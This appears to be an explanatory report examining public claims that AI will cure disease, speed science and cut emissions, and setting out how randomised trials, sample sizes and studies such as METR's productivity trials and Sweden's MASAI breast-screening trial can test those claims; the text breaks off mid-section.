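# Claims that AI benefits the public, and the evidence for them

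## What are people told AI will do for them?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that do work people once thought needed a human mind, such as spotting a tumour in a scan, forecasting a storm or answering a question in plain English. The companies that build these systems and the governments that buy them work hard to tell the public what the systems are good for. A public account of AI's benefits, whether from a company, a government or a campaign, is a *benefit narrative*. Most contain one or more of four promises: an end to major diseases, faster science, cheaper and better public services, and a solution to climate change.

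The boldest promise is about disease. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, began marketing its shares with a video in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, replied that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness in ten years is impossible, the journalist Constantin reported in *Can AI cure cancer?* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had told CBS News in April 2025 that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade.

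The usual promise about science is that AI will greatly speed it up. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in *Advancing the next era of national science* (July 2026) that its most advanced models can help "compress decades of scientific progress into years". Its event page *Using AI to Fast-Track Scientific Breakthroughs* describes the ambition as 25 years of progress in five. Governments make similar promises. On 24 November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to link the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and instruments with AI. The programme aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, according to the US Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke of cutting discovery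 "from years to days or even hours", according to Scientific American.

The promises about public services are more modest and mostly concern paperwork. The UK government's *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* describes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf, which would fill in forms and book appointments with national services as soon as 2027. According to a second UK government press release, *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*, Anthropic is building assistants for job seekers and Meta is paying $1 million to bring AI experts into government. British ministers have also said they hope to save £45 billion.

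The best-known climate figure comes from two Google executives, Matias and Brandt (2023), who wrote in *Accelerating climate action with AI* that AI could mitigate 5 to 10% of global greenhouse gas emissions. They cited a report by Google and the Boston Consulting Group. A Google policy roadmap for the EU later repeated the figure, and ESG News' *Google releases AI policy roadmap to help EU achieve climate neutrality* gave 2030 as the deadline in its summary of the roadmap. The energy analyst Ketan Joshi has since found that the evidence for the figure amounts to little more than a blog post, according to Global Warming Is Real's *How Big Tech Greenwashes AI's Climate Benefits* (2026). Matias and Brandt also quote a forecast that the world needs to cut emissions by 43% by 2030, so even if their figure is right, AI would supply at most roughly a quarter of that cut.

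### Four kinds of claim

These promises cover different subjects and are also different kinds of claim, and the kind of claim determines what evidence could support it.

A *forecast* is about what will happen. Amodei's sentence to investors is one. The Genesis Mission's doubling is perhaps half forecast and half target.

A *capability claim* is a claim that an AI system can do a task. People usually support it with a test score or a set of simulated cases. Kevin Weil, who leads OpenAI's science team, said recent models are "really at the frontier of human abilities". One of his examples, reported in The Decoder's *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering*, was GPQA, a test of PhD-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Human experts score around 70% on it. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39%, and its successors have scored higher than the experts.

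A *claim of use* is a count of users or activity. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) reports roughly 1.3 million weekly ChatGPT users who focus on advanced science and mathematics, and 8.4 million messages a week on such topics, which is six or seven per person. OpenAI says these users include students as well as researchers.

An *outcome claim* is a claim that people's lives measurably improved because somebody used AI. For example, Google estimates that nine of its products helped individuals, cities and partners cut 41 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025. The benefit to any particular person is indirect, but the claim is about a change in the world rather than a test result or a headcount. Google estimated the reduction for each product separately and added the nine together, so the total is only as accurate as those estimates.

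Evidence for one kind of claim does not establish the next. Capability does not establish use, because a model that answers physics questions at expert level may be of little help in a laboratory where the delay comes from an instrument with a six-week queue. Use does not establish outcome either, because the headcount of 1.3 million includes people regardless of whether they benefited. Some may have finished a proof they would otherwise have abandoned, some would have found the same answer in a textbook, and some presumably lost an afternoon to a wrong answer.

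Claims about AI go furthest beyond the evidence when they use a capability to support a forecast. In September 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reported Amodei's prediction alongside the news that Claude had discovered a molecular machine that may be a new mechanism for editing genes. The discovery is fair evidence that language models can contribute to biology. But before it can lead to a cure, researchers have to confirm that the mechanism can edit genes reliably, turn it into a treatment, test it in animals and then in people, show that it works better than existing treatments, win approval and find the money. Most of this then has to be repeated for the next disease.

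Hassabis's forecasts similarly leave out the time that clinical trials take. He told CBS News that AI might cut the time to design a drug from ten years to months or even weeks, and Fortune (2026) reported his belief that drug discovery could become "1,000 times more efficient". At that point, in February 2026, the drug company he runs, Isomorphic Labs, had cancer drugs in preclinical testing, the stage before any human takes them, and hoped to start clinical trials by the end of the year. A thousandfold gain in drug discovery, if it comes, would not make a tumour respond any sooner in a trial that needs to follow patients for years.

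### Predictive and generative AI

The word "AI" is a second source of confusion. *Predictive AI* covers systems that learn to classify or forecast one kind of thing, such as cancers in scans or the paths of storms. *Generative AI* covers systems that produce text, images or code, such as the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. The two usually learn from different data, make different mistakes and serve different users. How well a program finds cancers in scans is therefore not evidence of how well a chatbot gives medical advice, or vice versa.

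Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) names the nine products behind the company's total of 41 million tonnes, including fuel-efficient routing in maps, Nest thermostats, a system for timing traffic lights, a tool for planning solar panels and Waymo's driverless cars. None of the nine is a chatbot, so anyone who cites the total to excuse the electricity chatbots use is crediting them with the results of other technologies.

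Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, cites the linguist Emily Bender, who argues that companies use the benefits of narrow, well-defined tools to justify building "everything machines", which did not produce those benefits. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, coined the term "Zeitgeist AI" for a use of "AI" so vague that it includes statistics, apps and the internet, and quotes a 2022 German report which found that public bodies often described projects as AI when they ran on conventional software. Coyne (2026), in *Cutting Through the AI Hype*, a briefing for public service organisations, warns that many companies' claims about their current products are really claims about what those products will do later.

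The distinction between chatbots and predictive models is not always sharp. A chatbot can call on a predictive model to do a calculation, and many scientists use both in one project. In such cases, readers need to know which part of the system the study tested.

### What US senators heard

Lawmakers hear these promises too. In 2023 and 2024, a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings on AI oversight, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of recorded testimony. Leach sorted passages of one to six lines from the testimony into themes and found three ideas that industry witnesses kept invoking and senators took up: that AI has tremendous potential benefits, that it is inevitable, and that its development in America serves American values.

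A majority of the 21 witnesses had some tie to the technology industry, but Leach's description of them as "overwhelmingly" from it seems too strong. The paper lists eight simply as industry, including Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Three more combine industry with academia or ethics research, and two had left the industry. The other eight were four academics, three people from the media business and one state official. Leach also gives the industry's share at one point as ten of sixteen, which does not fit the total of 21.

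Leach says the benefits were "frequently" unrealised possibilities but gives no count, because the method selects representative passages and does not tally them. At the first hearing, Altman said OpenAI hoped its tools would one day help make new discoveries and address problems like climate change and cancer, then added: "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." At the second hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, spoke of AI's "enormously productive uses" and listed curing cancer, screening X-rays and technology that can help stop climate change. Leach argues that the qualification had disappeared by the time the senator spoke, which is true at least of these two quotations. Blumenthal's list also grouped X-ray screening, a predictive tool that hospitals could already buy, with a cure for cancer, which did not exist.

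People with nothing to sell were optimistic too. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, estimated that artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people in every area, would have a cash value of at least $14 quadrillion. Leach calculates that this is 222 times the value of the whole US stock market, and notes that Russell did not explain to the hearing where the estimate came from.

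The modest half of Altman's 2023 forecast, that AI would help make new discoveries, has since come true, but the half about cancer has not. Claude's molecular machine is one example of such a discovery.

### Why promises come before results

Researchers in the *sociology of expectations* study how promises about a new technology attract money, allies and permission before the technology has any results. Their central idea is that promises help determine which technologies get built, because people act on them by investing, changing jobs, writing budgets and holding off on rules.

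AI has fit this description from the start. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and their colleagues introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 plan for a research conference at Dartmouth, partly, Rehak notes, to solicit research funds. Amodei's audience in November 2026 was deciding whether to buy shares. Promises also help recruit people. Jonah Cool, a cell biologist who heads Anthropic's life sciences partnerships, told Fortune (2026) that he drew inspiration from a 2024 essay in which Amodei argued that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. Cool was speaking as Anthropic announced partnerships with two research organisations, the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. Permission is harder to observe, but Leach thinks it was at stake in the Senate, and that the size of the promised benefits served to make any harm look worth it.

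It is easy to slide from this into treating every promise as a trick, and that would be a mistake. A forecast cannot have outcome evidence yet. Nobody can run a trial of a medicine that does not exist, and a society that paid only for proven benefits would never pay for the research that proves them. Promises can also coordinate useful work. Trump's order gave the Department of Energy 60 days to pick 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to show that its plan could make progress on at least one, Scientific American reported. OpenAI then pledged $4 million of access to its coding tool for about 2,000 Genesis researchers, and $3 million of computing for two large projects. One would look for better superconductors. The other would map which scientific problems AI can already advance and which still need new evidence from the physical world. Work like that could be worth having even if American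 science never doubles its productivity. (OpenAI also offered participating researchers up to $10 million of usage for every $2.5 million they spend, so the ally is a customer too.)

This defence works for forecasting in general, but less well for a forecast that could never fail. Readers can reasonably ask of any forecast today whether it has a date, whether both sides would agree that it had failed, and what reasons the forecaster gives. Amodei's statement to investors does well on the first two, because people will be able to tell at the end of 2036 whether heart disease is a relic. Almost no outcome would disprove Hassabis's version, that the end of disease "could be within reach". Anthropic's founders were also more careful in writing than Amodei was on video. Their letter to investors described AI as "potentially curing" the diseases in question.

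Three months before the video for investors came out, Amodei himself criticised such promises. In August 2026 he wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, is that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world", and he vowed to avoid empty promises until there were real accomplishments, according to Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*. In the same post, which Willison (2026) excerpts, he called the claim that AI will cure cancer "more a cliche than it is inspiring" and said most people find it deceptive. Opinion polls do show widespread scepticism about AI.

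### The basic vocabulary of evidence

Outcome claims are the ones that studies can settle. Nearly all such studies use the same few terms, which one example can illustrate. Suppose a health service buys a program that helps doctors read chest scans, and a year later fewer patients die of lung disease.

The drop alone shows very little, because deaths might have fallen anyway, for example because a new drug arrived or fewer people smoked. The health service needs a *comparison group* of similar patients whose doctors did not have the program, to show what would have happened without it. Making sure the patients are similar is hard. If the keenest hospitals adopted the program first, their patients may have done better because those hospitals already gave better care. A *randomised trial* deals with this by having a computer choose at random which patients (or hospitals) get the program. With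 enough of them, the two groups come out alike in age, illness, quality of care and everything else, including things nobody thought to record.

Researchers in such a trial will measure many things, and some will look good by luck. If they check 20 unrelated results, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. So a well-run trial names its main test, called the *primary outcome*, in advance. Here the primary outcome would be deaths, and the other results would be supporting evidence.

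The trial might also find that doctors with the program read each scan in six minutes instead of ten. That is a *process measure*, a result about how the work gets done rather than how people fare. Many of the numbers in benefit narratives are process measures. Constantin reported that Anthropic's founders told investors that, with the company's help, a clinical trial report that once took months to write can be ready in minutes. In the Government Digital Service's *Our roadmap for modern digital government* (2026), British officials reported that reviewing each reply to a public consultation took a median of 23 seconds with an AI tool called Consult. Both may be real improvements, and a saved hour is worth something to the person who gets it back, but neither number shows whether patients get better drugs or citizens get policies that take more notice of what they wrote.

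Finally, any result from a sample is partly due to chance, so it should come with a *confidence interval*, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data. If 200 of 10,000 patients die in the comparison group and 180 of 10,000 die in the group with the program, a press release could truthfully announce 10% fewer deaths. The standard error of the difference between two death rates, p₁ and p₂, in groups of n patients each is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n), which here is about 19 deaths per 10,000. The trial's best estimate is 20 fewer deaths per 10,000 patients, but the usual 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of that estimate, runs from 58 fewer to 18 more. The program might prevent many deaths or cause some, and a trial of 20,000 people was too small to determine which.

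## How can a benefit from AI be measured?

The chest-scan trial of 20,000 people was too small because nobody had calculated in advance how many patients it would take to answer the question. Sample size is one of several things evaluators have to decide before anyone uses a tool, and a second hypothetical case shows how these decisions fit together. Suppose a chain of clinics is considering buying a program that reads a patient's notes during the visit and warns the clinician about a diagnosis they may have missed. Now, 2.0% of patients die or need emergency hospital care within 30 days of a visit, and the clinics hope the program will cut this to 1.5%.

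### The steps of an evaluation

Evaluators first specify the outcome, which here is death or emergency admission within 30 days. They count it for every patient who visits, including those for whom the program raised no warning. If they counted it only for patients with warnings, they would have no comparison group, because clinicians without the program see no warnings.

The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) also tells evaluators to write down a *theory of change*, the chain of events that should lead from the tool to the outcome. In the clinics, the program has to pick the right patients, clinicians have to read the warning and change the treatment, and the new treatment has to work. If patients do no better and clinicians dismissed nine warnings in ten, the evaluators will have a likely explanation.

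The comparison group is harder to define for AI than for a drug. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had studied how access to a language model changes people's performance, nearly always in randomised trials. One pointed out that studies of AI coding assistants compare them with whatever programmers had before, which already included autocomplete. Likewise, clinicians in the comparison group may have a chatbot on their phones. The evaluators should then state that the trial measures what the program adds to having that chatbot.

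Assigning the tool is easier because a digital tool can be switched on for some users and not others. Under the UK guidance, evaluators can randomise who gets access, when they get it, or who is encouraged and trained to use a tool that is open to everyone. The usual problem is that people in the comparison group get hold of AI anyway. Researchers told Paskov and colleagues that they deal with this by handing out restricted laptops, or by holding an "amnesty" after the study in which participants can admit to cheating without penalty.

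The evaluators then measure the outcome the same way in both groups. Clinicians can see whether warnings appear on their screens, so the trial cannot hide the tool from them the way a drug trial can use a placebo to hide who gets the drug. But the person who decides whether an admission counts as an emergency doesn't have to know which group the patient was in.

The analysis compares patients according to the group they started in, whether or not their clinician used the program. If *p₀* is the share of patients with a bad outcome in the comparison group and *p₁* the share in the group with the program, three formulas describe the effect:

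- risk difference = p₀ − p₁
- risk ratio = p₁ / p₀
- number needed to treat = 1 / (p₀ − p₁)

If the program works as well as the clinics hope, the risk difference is 0.020 − 0.015 = 0.005, or five fewer bad outcomes per 1,000 patients. The risk ratio is 0.75, a 25% reduction in risk. The number needed to treat is 200, so the program has to cover 200 patients to prevent one bad outcome. The risk ratio can mislead on its own. In a healthier population where only 0.2% of patients would otherwise come to harm, the same 25% reduction would mean covering 2,000 patients to prevent one bad outcome.

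The number needed to treat can also be used to calculate costs and harms. If the program costs £3 per patient, preventing one bad outcome costs £600 in fees. If its false warnings send 4% of patients for needless tests, eight people are tested needlessly for each bad outcome prevented. Most people would accept that trade for a blood test, but fewer would for a biopsy.

### What each design can show

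The cheapest way to test the program is on *simulated cases*, which are invented or past patients whose correct diagnosis the evaluators already know. Such a test can support a capability claim but not an outcome claim. Reiter, in *AI for Healthcare* (2026), cites a study by Bean and colleagues in which language models answered medical queries well when given them directly or when talking to a simulated patient, but poorly when talking to real people, who get confused and forget things. Reiter concludes that such tests can screen out bad systems but cannot identify good ones. That seems right, and screening is still worth doing because a program that fails on simulated cases should not be used in a clinic.

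A *before-and-after comparison* sets this year's outcomes against last year's. As with the chest scans, it doesn't show whether the outcomes would have changed anyway. Clinics are also most likely to buy such a program after an unusually bad year, which tends to be followed by a more ordinary one whether or not they buy anything. The design is good enough when nothing else could plausibly explain the change, which is almost never the case for deaths or hospital admissions. It is the case when, for example, a program does in four seconds a calculation that used to take three days.

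In a *matched comparison*, evaluators pair each patient whose clinician used the program with a similar patient whose clinician did not. Pairing accounts for recorded differences, such as age and illness, but not for unrecorded ones, such as how conscientious the clinicians are.

A *staggered rollout*, in which different places get the tool at different times, is better. Evaluators can subtract the change in places still waiting from the change in places that have the tool, a method called *difference-in-differences*. If bad outcomes fall from 2.0% to 1.6% in clinics that have the tool and from 2.1% to 1.9% in clinics still waiting, the estimated effect is a fall of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 percentage points. The method assumes that, without the tool, both groups would have changed by the same amount.

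Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used this design on 300 million work events from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Programmers produced more code, but the firms' software output did not rise as much. With AI agents, the delay came from colleagues taking longer to review the code. Because the firms chose when to adopt, other changes at a firm around that time could explain some of the difference. Randomizing the order of a rollout removes this problem and makes the rollout a proper trial. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called phased launches an underused opportunity, because companies rarely give a new product to everyone at once anyway.

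*Individual randomisation* gives the cleanest comparison when the tool affects one person at a time. It works badly in the clinics because a clinician who sees a warning about one patient may remember the lesson when treating the next, who is in the comparison group. This *spillover* makes the two groups more alike, so the program looks less useful than it is. The usual remedy is *cluster randomisation*, in which a computer assigns everyone in a group, such as a clinician's patients, a clinic or a school, to the same treatment. This requires a much larger sample.

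Some tools are meant to give the same results for less work, and evaluators can test them with a *non-inferiority trial*. MASAI, a large Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, used this design. Before the trial, evaluators set a margin, which is the largest worsening they would accept. Suppose the clinics wanted the program to replace a second clinician's check, and set a margin of 0.3 percentage points. The program would pass if the confidence interval ran from 0.2 points better to 0.2 points worse. It would fail if the interval ran from 0.1 points better to 0.4 points worse, even though that interval includes no difference. A pass shows that saving the work did not make patients' results worse by more than the margin, not that their results improved. Choosing the margin is partly a moral judgement, since 0.3 points means up to three more people harmed per 1,000.

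### Why trials settle for process measures

A common rule of thumb for the number of people in each group is

n ≈ 16 p(1 − p) / d²

where *p* is the average of the two risks and *d* is the difference between them. The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 15.7. The 1.96 is the same number that sets the width of a 95% confidence interval, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% *power*, a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

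For the clinics, *p* is 0.0175 and *d* is 0.005, so *n* is 16 × 0.0175 × 0.9825 / 0.000025, or roughly 11,000 people per group. Because the formula divides by the square of *d*, detecting small effects requires very large groups. The chest-scan trial had 10,000 patients per group but would have needed about 75,000.

That number applies when patients are randomised individually. If clinicians are randomised instead, the trial needs more patients. Patients of the same clinician resemble one another a little, because they are affected by the same clinician's habits and often live in the same neighbourhood, so each extra patient from one clinician adds less information than a patient from a new one. Statisticians measure this resemblance with the *intra-cluster correlation*, *r*, and multiply the sample size by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)r, where *m* is the number of patients per cluster.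 With 90 patients per clinician and a correlation of only 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 89 × 0.01 = 1.89. The trial now needs about 21,000 patients per group, or some 230 clinicians with the program and 230 without. Following each clinician for longer would help only to a limited extent, because at this correlation even unlimited patients from one clinician provide no more information than 100 independent patients.

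If the evaluators instead measure whether clinicians order the right test, and expect the program to raise this from 50% to 60% of visits, the formula gives about 400 patients per group, or 750 with the same design effect. Nine clinicians per group could supply that many. A team with two years of funding could run this trial but not the other. Many evaluators therefore settle for a process measure, often for honest reasons.

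Even so, many AI trials are too small to detect anything but large effects. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. A trial with 110 people split into two equal groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 27 percentage points in a yes-or-no result near 50%, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) want new causal claims to meet a stricter standard, with a 0.5% chance of a false alarm instead of the usual 5%. This would raise the required sample from 11,000 to about 18,000.

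A process measure can reasonably stand in for an outcome when other research has closely linked the two. Lowering blood pressure, for example, is known to prevent strokes. Without such a link, a gain in the process can lead to a smaller gain in the outcome. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which programmers with AI tools increased their coding activity by up to 180% but their projects by only 50% and their releases by 30%. They also put more apps in the popular app stores, but downloads did not rise to match.

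### Why people misjudge the time they save

Time saved is the most common process measure in claims about generative AI, and users often report the figure themselves. To do so, they have to guess how long the job would have taken without the tool. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), the UK's Department for Business and Trade asked staff for this guess, subtracted the time they had actually taken, and observed a few tasks as a check.

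METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, has shown how far off such guesses can be. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who work on large open-source projects, software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The programmers listed 246 real jobs of about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the jobs with AI took 19% longer. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

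The programmers reported the measured times themselves, noting how long each job took as they finished it, and the researchers had screen recordings to check how they had worked. This helps to locate the error. The programmers misjudged how the job they had done compared with one they had not done, and randomisation supplied that comparison.

This study's results may not hold for AI in general. The programmers knew their projects well, after working on them for five years on average, and they used the tools of early 2025. The 95% interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. A reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, put the probability that AI slowed such work on average at 66 to 79%. It also estimated that if effects vary between settings as much as they do in medicine and economics, repeat trials could find that work with AI takes anywhere from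 55% less time to 193% more. The evidence that the programmers misjudged AI's effect on their speed is stronger, because even at the favourable end of METR's interval they were wrong by 22 percentage points.

Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 jobs. METR (2026) reported that jobs with AI took the returning programmers 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and the new ones 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers both figures unreliable and probably too low, because some programmers refused to do half their jobs by hand and so didn't join, and 30 to 50% of those who did join held back jobs that they didn't want to do without AI. One compared working without it to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber. METR also paid $50 an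 hour instead of $150, which probably led more programmers to refuse.

Since then, METR has tried several ways around the problem. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, asking about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. The gap is plausible because AI makes it quick to build things, such as an elaborate dashboard, that would not have been worth building before. These figures are self-reports, mostly from people who chose to answer, and METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 study, gave the lowest figures of any group.

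METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model's estimates instead of workers' own guesses. The model read 5,305 transcripts of seven METR employees' sessions with a coding agent and estimated how long each task would have taken by hand, which gave time savings factors from about 1.5 to 13. The range is too wide, and the sample of seven people at one organisation too small, for this to count as a measurement.

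METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) uses the most promising alternative, which is to give everyone AI and randomise which model they get. Participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Under this design, participants don't have to give up AI and can't hold back a task. However, the trial measures only the gain from one model to the next, not what either adds to unaided work.

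METR has also looked at a whole company, Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that there was no comparison group and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Together, these results make it likely that AI now speeds up programmers, perhaps by a lot. The 2025 slowdown no longer describes the tools, but it remains a good reason not to rely on users' estimates of how much time they save.

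### Standards for evaluations

Medicine has the most developed rules. CONSORT is a checklist of what the report of a randomised trial must contain, and *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (2020) extended it to AI as CONSORT-AI, with 14 new items. Researchers have to report, among other things, which version of the algorithm they tested, what skills its users needed and how people and the system worked together. A companion checklist, SPIRIT-AI, covers the plan researchers write before a trial, including what they will do if the model changes. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers an earlier stage, when a few clinicians first use a system on real patients and the main questions are whether it is safe and whether people use it as its designers expected.

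All three are reporting standards. A trial can satisfy every item and still measure the wrong thing, although readers can then notice this more easily. Kelly and colleagues also object that CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI assume a medical setting and a tool that doesn't change. Their own 33 guidelines are meant for trials of AI in any field and cover, for example, keeping the model version fixed and checking whether the comparison group used AI.

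For public services, the UK guidance tells evaluators to consider a randomised trial first and use other designs only if a trial is not feasible or appropriate. It also tells them to record how the service performed before the tool was introduced, check whether effects differ between groups of people, and state which model they used and how. The guidance supplements the Magenta Book, the Treasury's handbook on evaluation. Civil Service World's *Treasury publishes 'significantly revised' Magenta Book* reported that a 2026 revision of the handbook recommends registering evaluation plans in advance. Advance registration makes it much harder to replace a disappointing primary outcome with a more favourable one.

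In poorer countries, researchers do much of this work through J-PAL, a network that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes. J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026) says that data on engagement and technical performance cannot show whether people learn more, earn more or live in better health, and that completed studies are still scarce. J-PAL's funding programme, Project AI Evidence, has a dozen evaluations under way, according to J-PAL's *What we heard—and learned—at the India AI Impact Summit*. One, described in J-PAL's *Leading on AI for Social Good*, evaluates a government health programme in Tamil Nadu that uses AI to flag adults at risk of heart attacks.

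Not every small charity with a chatbot can afford a full trial. The Agency Fund's *Rethinking AI Evaluation for the Social Sector* therefore proposes four levels of evaluation, building on work with J-PAL and the Center for Global Development. IDinsight's *How AI evaluation works in practice* lists them: the model's outputs, the product, the user's feelings and behaviour, and the development outcome. If first-level tests show that a farming chatbot gives bad advice, the team can fix it before anyone pays for a trial of its effect on harvests. The risk is that teams stop at the second level but present their results to donors as if they had reached the fourth.

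### Do models change too fast for trials?

IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* reports that some people in the social sector want to give up on randomised trials because AI changes too quickly for the trials to keep up. The worry is reasonable. Taken at face value, METR's estimate of AI's effect on the programmers who returned for its second study went from a slowdown to a speed-up within a year. Models can also change without notice in the middle of a study. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse requests more often while the researcher's team was still designing its experiment, and that the earlier version was no longer available.

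Trials are usually slow because their outcomes take time to appear, and rarely because they are randomised. The clinics have to wait 30 days to see who ends up in hospital, whatever design they choose, and a study of five-year cancer survival takes at least five years with or without a comparison group. Giving up the trial would save some administration, but the clinics could no longer tell what caused the result.

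A *platform trial* saves time by keeping one trial running and letting treatments enter and leave it. Britain's RECOVERY trial tested Covid-19 treatments this way in 2020 and found within about 100 days that a cheap steroid, dexamethasone, saved lives. The clinics could start with version 1 of the program, add version 2 as a third group in June, and drop version 1 if it proved useless. They would compare each version only with comparison patients who visited in the same months. But the clinics would still have to recruit 21,000 patients for each version, so if the supplier releases a new model every three months, only a very large health service could keep up.

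Continuous monitoring is less demanding. After buying the program, the clinics would keep tracking bad outcomes every month and investigate if they rose. On its own, this is a before-and-after comparison with the usual weaknesses. It becomes much more informative if a random tenth of clinics go without the program, or keep the old version, for a while after each update. The UK guidance similarly recommends quick evaluations after each change and a full one at regular intervals.

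A third reply is to test the service instead of the model version. The clinics are buying a warning service, which includes the training, the screen design and whatever model the supplier runs that month, so they can randomise access to the whole service. Paskov and colleagues note that such a comparison can stay valid as long as every participant gets the updates at the same time, although the result then describes a changing system over a certain period. Kelly and colleagues prefer to keep the model version fixed. The better choice depends on the claim being tested. A health service deciding whether to renew a contract needs evidence about the service, while a company that says a particular model saves lives needs a trial of that model.

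How quickly a result goes out of date also depends on what limited the benefit. In the firms Chen and Stratton studied, it was partly human review, and a model that writes code faster would not by itself shorten the queue for review. If the clinics' trial fails because the program misses diagnoses, next year's model could succeed, but if it fails because clinicians ignore correct warnings, a better model will probably fail too. So the trial should record how often the warnings were right and how often clinicians acted on them, even though neither is the primary outcome.

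## Does AI that reads scans and predicts risk make patients healthier?

Researchers have had more time to test predictive AI in medicine than chatbots, and they have run dozens of randomised trials of it. The largest in cancer screening is MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial. Its results were good, but the press release overstated them.

### Sweden's breast-screening trial

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, X-rays that can show breast cancer before anyone feels a lump. But breast radiologists are in short supply, and most mammograms show nothing wrong. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could pick out the few that need a second reader.

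*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial in which a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to standard double reading or to reading with AI support between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score as they read, and at the end of each reading they switched on marks showing where the program had found something suspicious. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

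The results below also draw on the trial's final paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
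| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers diagnosed after a clear screening | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The 44% cut in reading work is the most certain result. It measures workload rather than patients' health, but it matters where women wait because there are too few radiologists. The radiologists also found 29% more cancers (confidence interval 9% to 51%) while calling back only seven more healthy women.

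Other hospitals may not match MASAI's 29% increase in detection. Hernström and colleagues cite two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, in which AI raised detection by only 4 to 5%. They suggest that the difference may come from the software or from how radiologists used it. MASAI's radiologists knew which women were at high risk and could examine their images more closely. A hospital that buys a different program, or hides the risk scores from its radiologists, might get a smaller benefit.

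### "Not worse" became "12% fewer"

Finding more cancers at screening helps women only if it prevents harm later. The trial's primary outcome was therefore the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years. These cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. If radiologists with AI were missing dangerous tumours because they read fewer images twice, the missed tumours would raise this rate.

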